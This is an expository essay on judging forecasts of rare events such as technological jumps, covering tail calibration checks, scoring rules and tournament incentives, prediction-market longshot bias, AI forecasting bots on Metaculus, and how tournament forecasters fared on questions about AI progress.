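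One of two proposed ways to check the tail directly is the occurrence check, which compares how often values exceed a high threshold with how often the forecasts implied they would. If 1,000 forecasts gave an average chance of 1 percent, about ten values should exceed the threshold. If 30 do, the forecasts understated the chance by a factor of three.

The severity check measures how far those values exceeded the threshold. For each value, the analyst takes the forecast distribution of values above the threshold and finds what fraction of it lies below the actual value. These fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the jumps were larger than the forecasts implied.

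Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who gives every extreme value a tenth of its true probability fails the occurrence check but passes the severity check, because the relative chances of large and very large jumps are right. Allen and colleagues also describe a forecaster who is right on average about how often values exceed the threshold but has no information about which cases will be extreme. That forecaster passes the occurrence check but badly underestimates the size of the largest values.

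The checks are only a partial remedy. Tail calibration is defined for increasingly high thresholds, but fewer observations exceed each one, so an analyst has to stop at a threshold that enough values have passed. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out when the analyst pools all the forecasts. Allen and colleagues applied their method to European rainfall, which provides far more data than technological records do. With ten values above the threshold, an analyst could notice a threefold error in how often jumps happen, but would learn little about the shape of the distribution above that threshold.

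An organiser interested in one particular jump can avoid much of this difficulty by also asking for the probability that the record will pass a stated level. The outcome is then yes or no, so the organiser can score the forecast directly with the Brier score, the log score or a beta-family score.

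## Rewarding and ranking forecasters when the event rarely happens

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters a reason to be honest only if they care about their expected score. But many tournaments give prizes or titles to whoever scores best. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top 2 percent of forecasters the title of superforecaster. Someone who wants to finish near the top may have a better chance if they report a probability far from the one they believe.

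### How a prize changes the best answer

Suppose three people forecast whether a technological jump will happen this year, and the one with the best Brier score wins. One of them believes the chance is 2 percent and expects the others to say 1 and 5 percent. Reporting 2 percent cannot win, because the 1 percent forecast scores better if nothing happens and the 5 percent forecast scores better if the jump occurs. Reporting zero gives this forecaster, by their own estimate, a 98 percent chance of winning. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for an event with an even chance.

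In a large contest, forecasters can sometimes improve their chance of winning by overstating the probability of the event. Suppose 60 rivals say zero, one says 5 percent, and a random draw settles ties. A forecaster who also says zero has a 1.6 percent chance of winning, while one who says 6 percent has a 2 percent chance.

Forecasters who are behind late in a contest also have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose only the question about the jump is still open, and a forecaster trails by 0.3 in total Brier score. If the leader says 2 percent, the trailing forecaster can win only if they say at least 19 percent and the jump happens. If they also believe the chance is 2 percent, saying 19 percent worsens their expected Brier score by just 0.029.

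Some contestants do choose their forecasts to improve their chance of placing well. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on college basketball by modelling the other entries as well as the games, then searching for the submission most likely to finish in the top five. Niall MacKay, who wrote *Who has the best probabilities?*, switched to more cautious forecasts to protect his lead with a few matches left in a football forecasting contest.

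The incentive to misreport is greatest when a tournament has few questions. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a tournament with five questions about quantities and 30 other players. A perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5 percent of the time when honest and 17.3 percent when misstating the uncertainty on two questions. In tournaments with more than about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

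### Awarding the prize by lottery

Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, prove that no contest without a random element can always make honesty strictly the best strategy. Their remedy is a lottery in which better forecasts bring a better chance of winning. With n contestants, each one wins with probability

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others),

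where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. Contestants cannot change their rivals' scores, so they maximise their chance of winning by maximising their own expected score, which means being honest.

For rare events, however, honesty barely improves a forecaster's chance of winning. In the three-person contest, a forecaster who believes 2 percent and says zero reduces their chance of winning by 0.02²/3, or about one in 7,500. The log score would penalize the zero more heavily, but the lottery works only with scores that have a limited range. The score from the previous section that puts half its weight mainly on low thresholds has a limited range and, if rescaled to fit the lottery, would make this reduction about six times as large.

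When there are several questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100 percent as the organiser adds questions. But Frongillo and colleagues show that, with n contestants, the number of questions needed grows in proportion to n log n, compared with log n for an ordinary contest in which everyone is honest. With 300 contestants, the lottery method needs roughly 300 times as many questions, ignoring constant factors.

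Another proposed random method needs far fewer questions but is only approximately truthful. Forecasters have no reason to report a probability more than a set distance from the one they believe. A distance of one percentage point would hardly matter for an event with a 50 percent chance, but it would allow someone who believes the chance is 1 percent to report zero.

The outcomes of questions about technology also tend to be correlated, because one advance can settle several of them. In *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events*, Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues (2023) find that if each event can be strongly correlated with up to b others, their guarantee requires b² times as many events, or 100 times as many when b is 10.

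A lottery also won't stop contestants from trying to rank first if they value being known as the best forecaster more than the prize. Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping the winners anonymous, though the organiser may then have to offer more money.

### Luck and skill in the rankings

Even when everyone is honest, the winner of a forecasting tournament may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions. The true probabilities ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the contestants' typical errors ranged from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won. The best contestants gave similar forecasts and so got similar scores, while some less accurate ones happened to err toward what occurred.

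This result depends on contestants making independent errors. In practice they read the same evidence and tend to be wrong together. When Aldous assumed larger errors, from 15 to 45 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, but the winner was still often someone outside the top few.

*Who has the best probabilities?* shows how to compare luck with skill for two people. Suppose one knows the true probability p of every event and the other is always off by d. The first person's average Brier score is better by d² in expectation, but over N questions luck changes the difference by a typical amount (one standard deviation) of

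2d × √(p(1 − p)/N).

If p is 50 percent and d is 10 points, the two amounts are equal after 100 questions. The worse forecaster still has about a 16 percent chance of finishing ahead at that point, and about a 2 percent chance after 400 questions. Rare events require many more questions. If the true chance is always 2 percent and the worse forecaster always says 1 percent, the same formula shows that it takes 784 questions to reduce the worse forecaster's chance of finishing ahead to about 16 percent, and 3,136 to reduce it to about 2 percent.

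Small tournaments can reward people who ignore rare events. Over 100 independent questions with a true chance of 2 percent each, someone who always says zero has a 13 percent chance of beating someone who always says 2 percent on Brier score, and a 27 percent chance of tying.

MacKay won a forecasting tournament on 64 World Cup matches by 0.002 in average score. Only a margin of about 0.02 would have made it almost certain that the winner was the best forecaster, so MacKay concluded that the win was probably luck.

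### An asymmetric payment for rare events

MacKay's paper also describes a score for forecasters of rare events such as earthquakes. A forecaster who reports probability q receives 1 − q if nothing happens and 1 − q + ln q if the event occurs. If the forecaster believes the probability is p, the expected score, p ln q + 1 − q, is highest when q equals p, so the rule is proper.

With a full fee of $1,000, a forecaster who says 2 percent receives $980 if the event does not happen that year and owes about $2,930 if it does. One who says 0.1 percent receives $999 or owes about $5,910.

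For small probabilities, this is almost the same as the log score with a fixed fee added. It differs more in the middle of the range. Forecasting 0.3 percent when the true chance is 3 percent lowers the expected score 60 times as much as forecasting 52.7 percent when the true chance is 50 percent. Under the log score, the ratio is 29.

As with the log score, the organiser has to forbid forecasts of zero. It is harder to collect what forecasters owe when the event happens. If the organiser never collects, forecasters receive nothing when the event happens, whatever they said, so their best strategy is to report a probability as close to zero as the rules allow. The organiser can avoid this by adding a fixed amount to every payment, large enough to cover the biggest possible loss.

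### Choosing which questions to answer

Forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their average Brier score without making better forecasts. Someone who knows that an event's true probability is q expects a Brier score of q(1 − q), which is highest, and therefore worst, at 50 percent. Sempere and Lawsen use this to prove that someone with an average score of p(1 − p), where p is below 50 percent, should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. Any other question would be expected to worsen the average, even if the forecaster knew the exact probability.

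For example, a forecaster with an average score of 0.16 has an incentive to skip every question between 20 and 80 percent and look for rare events. If this person has answered 50 questions and then answers 1 percent on 50 more about jumps that each have a 1 percent chance, the expected average falls to about 0.085. The record looks almost twice as good, though the forecaster may only have repeated a base rate.

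Some platforms average the difference between a forecaster's score and the crowd's, which can discourage good forecasters from answering questions about rare events. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5 percent chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. A forecast of zero beats the crowd by only 0.0025, or 0.005 on platforms whose Brier score counts both outcomes. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters beat the crowd by about 0.05 or more on average, so answering this question would lower their average even though they are the people best able to correct the crowd's forecast.

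Adding up the differences instead of averaging them removes this problem but rewards people for copying the crowd on every question. The copied forecasts then make the crowd's forecast slower to respond to news.

Averaging scores over time can also distort forecasts when an event closes a question early. Suppose an event has a 10 percent chance of happening in the first two weeks of a year-long question and cannot happen later. If it happens, those two weeks make up the forecaster's entire score, but if it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected score by reporting 74 percent during those weeks. For a 1 percent chance confined to the first day of a two-year question, the same calculation gives 88 percent (Sempere and Lawsen's figure of 99.86 percent is an arithmetic slip).

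They found this flaw in Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. Good Judgment told them that it knew of the problem and that its superforecasters used a separate platform with a proper scoring rule. The solution is to weight each day by the question's planned length, even if it closes early.

### When the answer comes too late

Some forecasts resolve too late for a reward to matter. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster on a question about antitrust lawsuits who stood to gain many points if the answer was Yes. A No would probably take five years to resolve, and the forecaster expected not to care by then. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of an employee asked for the chance that the firm will go bankrupt. An employee who can be paid only if the firm survives does best by answering zero.

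Reciprocal scoring lets an organiser pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into separate groups, and asks each person to predict another group's median forecast, paying more for closer predictions. If forecasters expect the other group to estimate the probability as accurately as it can, they can best predict its median by doing the same.

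Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, about four weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, a second (the reciprocal group) competed for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the reciprocal group did as well as the accuracy group, and both beat the controls. On a measure that used the full range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

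Lehmann points out that these participants were predicting superforecasters, who were competing on accuracy. The experiment therefore did not test two groups that predict only each other. In both the accuracy group and the reciprocal group, the prizes went to the five best scorers, which can encourage exaggeration. None of the experiment's questions were about rare events.

Pavel Atanasov and colleagues provide more direct evidence in a study of how scoring rules affect forecasts of low-probability events. Lehmann reports that they tested proxy scoring, which applies a proper scoring rule to each person's forecast but uses a combination of everyone's forecasts in place of the outcome. Proxy scoring made these forecasts more accurate than offering no incentive did, and worked about as well as the Brier score. Lehmann still considers the evidence for scoring without outcomes too weak to recommend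 its use in policy or business.

The main objection to these methods is that they reward shared errors. If every forecaster expects the others to say 0.1 percent, saying 0.1 percent pays best, even if the true chance is 5 percent. Someone who has seen an unpublished laboratory result would lose money by using it. Karger and colleagues reply that large teams are unlikely to miss useful information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. This argument applies to an obscure article but not to a result that a laboratory keeps secret.

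Agreement between groups is also weak evidence of accuracy. In a second study by Karger and colleagues, two teams of experienced forecasters ranked policies by how many COVID-19 deaths they would prevent, and the rankings were very similar. But the forecasters' median prediction for US deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000. Seven of the 19 who completed a follow-up survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* adds that forecasters could agree because they had found the same leading paper.

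Reciprocal scoring is best kept for questions that cannot be settled in time to score forecasts against the outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes it as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores.

### Designing the question set

An organiser can avoid many of these problems by scoring everyone against a common baseline. Before the tournament, the organiser gives each question a baseline probability, perhaps from a base rate, and later subtracts the baseline's score from each forecaster's. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 percent and a forecaster says 2 percent. Under the log score, the forecaster gains 1.39 if the event happens and loses 0.015 if it doesn't. Repeating the baseline scores zero, so nobody can build a good record from easy questions.

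Forecasters should have to answer every question. Sempere and Lawsen suggest filling any gaps with the crowd's median, but filling them with the baseline avoids giving people credit for other forecasters' work. Keeping the running scores private until all forecasts are submitted prevents people who are behind from working out how much they need to gamble.

Payments should be proportional to the score, with no bonus for reaching a threshold or a rank. The choice of score matters even when the same amount of money is at stake. Suppose the lowest allowed forecast is 0.1 percent and the largest possible penalty is $1,000. A forecaster who believes the probability is 2 percent but reports 0.1 percent loses an expected 36 cents under the Brier score and about $6 under the log score, compared with reporting 2 percent.

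The organiser can learn more from a small number of questions by adding near-miss thresholds, which are easier versions of the same feat. For each of 40 technologies, the organiser might ask about a gain equal to 100 years of earlier progress, with a chance of about 1 percent, and about smaller gains with chances of 5 and 20 percent. The expected numbers of events at the three thresholds would be 0.4, 2 and 8. These 120 questions provide much less information than 120 independent ones, because any technology that passes the highest threshold also passes the other two.

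Forecasters who predict near misses well may not be as good at predicting jumps that the earlier trend gave no sign of, such as the discovery of ceramic superconductors. The organiser should therefore report results separately for each threshold.

Finally, the organiser should publish every forecast with its date, baseline and score, because forecasters who control their own records can advertise only their successes. The organiser can give forecasts on open questions a provisional proxy score. Lehmann describes a test on two past tournaments in which combining proxy scores with scores from resolved questions identified skilled forecasters better than past results alone. The advantage shrank as more questions resolved, and in one tournament the proxy scores barely predicted final accuracy.

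## Testing whether one-percent forecasts come true one percent of the time

Once a person, panel, market or AI system has published enough forecasts, anyone can count how many of the events given a 1 percent chance happened. The count is hard to interpret because a few hundred such forecasts should produce only a few events, and chance can easily double or halve that number.

### How many forecasts a test needs

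Consider an analyst who wants to know whether a source's "1 percent" events really happen 1 percent of the time or 2 percent. The analyst accepts a 5 percent risk of failing an accurate source and wants an 80 percent chance of catching one whose events happen twice as often as stated. If p₀ is the stated rate and p₁ is the alternative, the number of independent forecasts needed is about

[(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

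For 1 and 2 percent, this gives about 800. The accurate source would then have about eight events and the other about 16.

Detecting large errors takes far fewer forecasts. About 30 are enough to tell a 1 percent rate from a 10 percent rate, because two or more events among 30 would occur about 4 percent of the time at the lower rate and 82 percent of the time at the higher one. Telling 0.1 percent from 0.2 percent takes about 8,000 forecasts.

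A record with no events is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it seems. If none of n events has happened, the highest event rate that would still give a 5 percent chance of that record is about 3/n. For someone who has made 50 forecasts of 1 percent, this limit is nearly 6 percent, so they could be understating the chances almost sixfold. It takes about 300 forecasts without an event to bring the limit down to 1 percent.

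All these figures assume that forecasts are independent, but forecasts about technology often aren't. If 800 forecasts cover 40 technologies, with 20 forecasts each and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes for the same technology, they provide about as much information as 276 independent ones. Revising a forecast every week adds no new outcomes.

Few sources make hundreds of forecasts of exactly 1 percent, but an analyst can add up a source's different small probabilities and compare the total with the number of forecasted events that happened. If a source has made 400 forecasts of 0.5 percent, 200 of 1 percent and 100 of 4 percent, the expected number of events is eight. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel out in the total.

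### What one surprise can teach

A single event can still change the mind of a reader who already had doubts. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a source's "1 percent" events really happen 10 percent of the time, and otherwise trusts the number. If the next such event happens, the chance that the source is unreliable becomes

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01) = 71 percent.

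After the surprise, the reader should raise the probability of the source's next "1 percent" event from 2.8 percent to about 7.4 percent. The reader's doubt would fall back to 20 percent only after about 24 such events in a row had failed to happen.

The result depends on how much the reader trusted the source and on the size of the suspected error. Someone who started with a 1 percent chance that the source was unreliable would end at 9 percent. If the suspected true rate were 2 percent instead of 10, the same surprise would raise a 20 percent chance of unreliability only to 33 percent.

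This calculation treats the surprise as the source's only relevant forecast. In practice, people hear about surprises because they happened, and the source may have made many other forecasts that nobody mentions. If it gave 1 percent to 100 independent events and exactly one occurred, the 20 percent doubt should fall to about 0.02 percent, since a true rate of 10 percent would almost certainly have produced more than one.

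### What forecasting tournaments found

The largest body of evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament run by the US government's Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA). In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. On average, people gave the outcome they considered most likely a 65.4 percent chance, and it happened 63.3 percent of the time.

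Calibration was worse at the extremes. Outcomes that people gave a 95 percent chance happened 90 percent of the time, so the alternatives happened twice as often as forecast. People were completely certain in 7.8 percent of forecasts and right in only 84 percent of those. Extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened did especially badly.

In experiments that Moore and colleagues cite, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977) found that people were too often wrong about general-knowledge questions even when they said they were certain.

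However, the 16 percent failure rate for forecasts made with certainty is a poor guide to rare events. IARPA avoided questions it thought had less than a 10 percent or more than a 90 percent chance of resolving yes, so a forecaster who said zero was usually ruling out something the question writers considered uncertain. Zero may be a much safer answer on a question about an obscure breakthrough that almost everyone considers unlikely.

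Moore and colleagues also found that confidence and accuracy rose together as a question's closing date approached, with confidence staying slightly too high. An hour of training reduced overconfidence from 4.3 to 2.0 percentage points among people working alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 points among those in teams. Calibration improved over a tournament year, but people with two or three years of experience were no better calibrated than those with one.

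### The value of precise numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30 percent but told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues, in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use the case to introduce a test of whether numbers carry more information than such phrases. They took 888,328 Good Judgment forecasts, made by 1,832 people on 380 questions, rounded each to the midpoint of a wider range, and measured how much this worsened the Brier scores.

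| Rounded to | Median increase in Brier score, all forecasters | Median increase, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal ranges | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Three equal ranges | 7.3% | 54.7% |
| Two equal ranges | 22.1% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters lost the most because their original scores were good. With seven ranges, every forecast from 0 to 14 percent becomes about 7 percent. If an event has a true chance of 1 percent, moving a correct forecast to that value raises the expected Brier score by 38 percent, though the absolute increase is about 0.004.

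For forecasts in this lowest range, rounding worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 32 percent at the median. Across all forecasters, it improved Brier scores by 0.5 percent at the median but worsened them by 3.4 percent on average. It improved the full group's log scores by 7.5 percent at the median and 1.1 percent on average. A 1 percent forecast from a superforecaster therefore deserves more weight than one from a typical participant.

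Friedman and colleagues' study does not show that superforecasters can tell 0.5 percent from 2 percent. By its measure, the average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 equal probability ranges, each about nine percentage points wide. About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five percentage points, so probabilities such as 1 or 2 percent were uncommon. The log-score analysis also replaced every zero with 1 percent, so it treated those two forecasts as the same.

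### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

The Good Judgment forecasts were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues studied forecasts over much longer horizons in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, participants estimated the chance that particular countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast changes to national borders.

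Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear proliferation, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and generalists 0.092, but chance could easily explain that difference. The proliferation specialists also beat a forecast that used the true frequency of new nuclear powers, which nobody could have known in advance. Their advantage over generalists came mainly from discrimination, since both groups were about equally well calibrated.

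These results rest on very few people and events. The study had 13 forecasters in 1988, including four proliferation specialists, and 34 in 1997, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine border specialists. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons by 2022 and vanished if there had been a nuclear war.

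The answer scale was also too coarse to test small probabilities. It moved in steps of 10 percentage points, and the researchers told people to choose zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zero, and each zero could mean anything from impossible to almost 5 percent.

### What cheap contracts paid

Prediction markets produce far more small probabilities than tournaments do. Many betting markets show a favourite–longshot bias, in which prices overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes and understate the chances of likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for this bias in 588 million trades on Polymarket, a large online market where a contract pays $1 if its outcome occurs. Polymarket groups related contracts into events, so a presidential election is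 one event with a contract for each candidate.

For purchases below 10 cents, the direction of the bias depended on how the researchers averaged the results.

| Weighting | Return if held to the end | Percent that paid out, minus average price in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Each contract equally | −6.3% | +0.24 |
| Each event equally | +4.1% | +0.20 |
| All purchases pooled | −19.3% | −0.23 |

Returns were negative when each contract counted equally because this gave more weight to events with many contracts, which tended to have lower returns. They were lowest in the pooled data because people spent the most on events where cheap contracts did badly. The pooled return is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −47 to +8 percent.

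The first row of the table has a negative return even though the contracts paid out more often than their prices implied. Returns are measured relative to price, so the cheapest contracts have a large effect on the average. For example, if a 1-cent contract never pays and a 9-cent contract pays 11 percent of the time, their prices are too low by an average of half a cent, but their returns are −100 and +22 percent, an average loss of 39 percent. Returns are useful to bettors, but payout frequency is more useful to readers who want probabilities.

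Together, the two pooled figures imply that contracts bought for less than 10 cents cost about 1.2 cents on average and paid out about 1.0 percent of the time, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 1.3 percent. This error is small compared with the tenfold disagreements common among forecasters, but it is an average over many kinds of event and could hide large errors in some of them.

In Polymarket's technology category, cheap contracts lost 20.7 percent when each counted equally and 18.9 percent when pooled, although the confidence interval for the pooled figure again includes zero. If the pooled loss applied evenly, a 5-cent contract would have about a 4 percent chance of paying out. In sports, cheap contracts made money on average by both measures.

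*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found a clearer bias on Kalshi, a federally regulated market in the United States. In its sample of more than 300,000 contracts, low-priced ones won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees.

The meaning of a price also depends on the subject and on how far away the outcome is. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket using the equation

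log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds implied by the price.

Suppose the log odds of an outcome equal a plus b times the log odds implied by its market price. If a is zero and b is 1, prices are well calibrated. If a is zero and b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 percent, so contracts on unlikely outcomes cost too much. On Kalshi, b was 1.83 for political contracts between a week and a month before they closed, and 0.69 for weather contracts in the last hour. Ignoring a, a price of 5 cents would mean a 0.5 percent chance for those political contracts and an 11.6 percent chance for those weather contracts. Across all subjects, b tended to be highest for outcomes more than a month away. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to 50 percent.

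These corrections should not be used for a 1-cent contract. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents because tiny price changes there cause large changes in log-odds.

### Why a 1-cent price is a poor 1 percent

The lowest possible price on Kalshi is 1 cent, so an event with a one-in-a-million chance can trade at the same price as an event with a 1 percent chance. A trader who believes the chance is 0.1 percent cannot express that by offering to sell for less.

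Betting against an unlikely event also ties up a lot of money for a small gain. A trader who is sure something will not happen can bet against a 1-cent contract by paying 99 cents to receive $1 when it closes. If the contract runs for two years, the return is about 0.5 percent a year. If the money could earn 4 percent a year elsewhere and the platform pays no interest, the trader would pay no more than 92.5 cents. A contract on an impossible event could therefore cost up to 7.5 cents without giving anyone a reason to bet against it. For a contract that closes in a week, that limit falls to less than a tenth of a cent, so the problem is greatest for forecasts made several years ahead.

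Trading fees reduce the gain further. *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026) gives the fee on a contract with price r as 0.05 × r × (1 − r). At 99 cents this is about 0.05 cents, or 5 percent of the trader's maximum gain. Someone buying the 1-cent side pays the same fee and needs a chance of about 1.05 percent to break even. At this rate, fees distort a long-dated price much less than tied-up money does.

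Fees and tied-up money do not fully explain the losses on Polymarket. Even in markets with no reported fee, cheap contracts lost 5.2 percent when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe weighted them equally. In some events, traders can use one deposit to back bets against several competing outcomes, which ties up less money and should make it easier to bet against longshots. Yet the pooled loss on cheap contracts was 25.8 percent in those events and 9.8 percent in the rest. The two groups contain different kinds of event, so tied-up money may still matter, but the comparison suggests that something else does too, such as buyers who overestimate small chances or enjoy a gamble.

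Even when contracts on unlikely events are overpriced, betting against them may not be profitable. In data up to May 2026, Qiu and Qiu found that cheap contracts on a city's highest temperature were overpriced by about 0.9 cents two days ahead. They then simulated betting against such contracts throughout July. The bets won 97.8 percent of the time, but each win earned too little to make up for the occasional losses. Overall, the bets lost 0.13 percent of the money staked before fees and 0.23 percent after fees. The overall loss could be due to chance, but the simulation showed no sign of a profit that would attract traders to correct the price.

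### Metaculus and AI forecasters near zero

Metaculus avoids these problems because it does not require its users to stake money, but its early record was too short to test small probabilities. Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions* (2016) grouped forecasts of 1 to 5 percent together but covered only the first 48 questions to resolve. Even if all 48 events had had a 3 percent chance, the chance that none happened would have been 23 percent.

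A later discussion, *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are*, reports that individual users' forecasts of 1 and 99 percent were "obviously overconfident". Events that users gave less than about a 20 percent chance also happened more often than forecast. The discussion reports no such problem with the lowest community medians, so a median of 1 percent may be more trustworthy than one user's forecast of 1 percent.

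AI forecasters have hardly been tested at probabilities near zero. In the contest that Metaculus held in early 2026, the professional forecasters led the team of bots by only 1.25 points per question over 99 questions, though nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. For an event that happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the professionals'. If the bots' forecast had been 1 percent and the professionals' 5 percent for a single event that occurred, the bots would have lost 161 points, or 1.6 points per question over the 99 questions, which is more than the professionals' entire lead.

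Some bot makers protect against such losses by capping, which means keeping every forecast between a chosen minimum and maximum. Suppose a bot outputs 0.1 percent and its maker raises it to 2 percent. Under the log score, this change lowers the bot's score by 0.019 if the event does not happen and raises it by 3.0 if it does. Capping therefore helps if the events the bot puts at 0.1 percent really happen more than about 0.64 percent of the time. That could easily be true of a bot that sometimes misreads a question or relies on old news.

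Among the winners of Metaculus' fall 2025 bot tournament, 38 percent capped their forecasts, and those that did tended to score better (a correlation of 0.48). The correlation may have been a coincidence, or the makers who used caps may also have been more careful in other ways. After the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots and found none with a statistically significant effect once it corrected for the number of tests.

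Capping forecasts can improve a bot's tournament score and still make the bot useless for rare events. A bot with a 2 percent minimum gives the same answer for a one-in-50 chance and a one-in-a-million chance. Metaculus' own bots have a milder version of this problem, because their instructions specify a percentage in the form "ZZ%", which suggests whole numbers.

Bot makers disagree about whether to adjust forecasts with a formula fitted to past results, such as multiplying the log odds by a constant. A constant of 0.8 turns 1 percent into 2.5 percent, while 1.2 turns it into 0.4 percent. Results on questions with forecasts near 50 percent do little to show which constant is better, because both change those forecasts very little.

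### From politics to technological jumps

Good calibration on political questions may not carry over to technological jumps. Elections and votes happen often, and forecasters soon find out whether they were right, whereas a jump may have no close precedent and a deadline years away. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* notes that few people have a public record of scored forecasts looking more than about a year ahead.

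Skill and bias also vary between subjects that seem similar. Specialists had an advantage on only one of two slow-moving subjects in world politics, proliferation and border changes. Le's estimates for Kalshi cover six subjects, none of which is technology. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record* reports that the community's average Brier score on yes-or-no questions about AI was 0.207, not far below the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent.

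A forecaster who puts the chance of a technological discontinuity near 1 percent has to decide whether it is closer to one in 30 or one in 1,000. IARPA's forecasting tournament barely tested that skill because its question writers avoided very unlikely events.

A good record in politics is still some reason to trust a forecaster on technology. Suppose a reader sees a 70 percent chance that the forecaster's calibration carries over, and thinks that otherwise the "1 percent" events happen 5 percent of the time. The reader should then treat a forecast of 1 percent as 2.2 percent. To replace that guess with evidence, the reader would need a long record of forecasts about technological jumps. At 100 independent questions a year, it would take eight years to collect the 800 forecasts needed to distinguish a 1 percent event rate from a 2 percent rate.

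## How forecasts of past technological jumps turned out

A well-known wrong forecast of a technological jump concerns nuclear energy. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech in London and soon realized that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, and nuclear weapons followed in 1945.

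Histories of the period complicate this story. Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986) recounts that Szilard did not know which element would sustain a chain reaction, tested several without success, and in December 1938 wrote to the British Admiralty to give up his secret patent on the idea. That month, chemists in Berlin found the evidence that neutrons split uranium. John Jenkin's *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011) adds that Rutherford was less dismissive in private and had advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

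The only numerical forecast in this episode dates from early 1939, when Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten percent. Within about two months, experiments in New York and Paris showed that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons. But the ten percent figure comes from Szilard's recollections many years later. Rutherford gave neither a probability nor a deadline. Nobody kept a list of the other advances that physicists of the 1930s dismissed, so we cannot tell how often such dismissals were right.

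### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) kept such a list. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how its 169 participants forecast first alone, then in groups of either superforecasters or experts, and finally in mixed groups. The organisers promised prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

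By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of them were about AI performance, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
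| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on all four questions.

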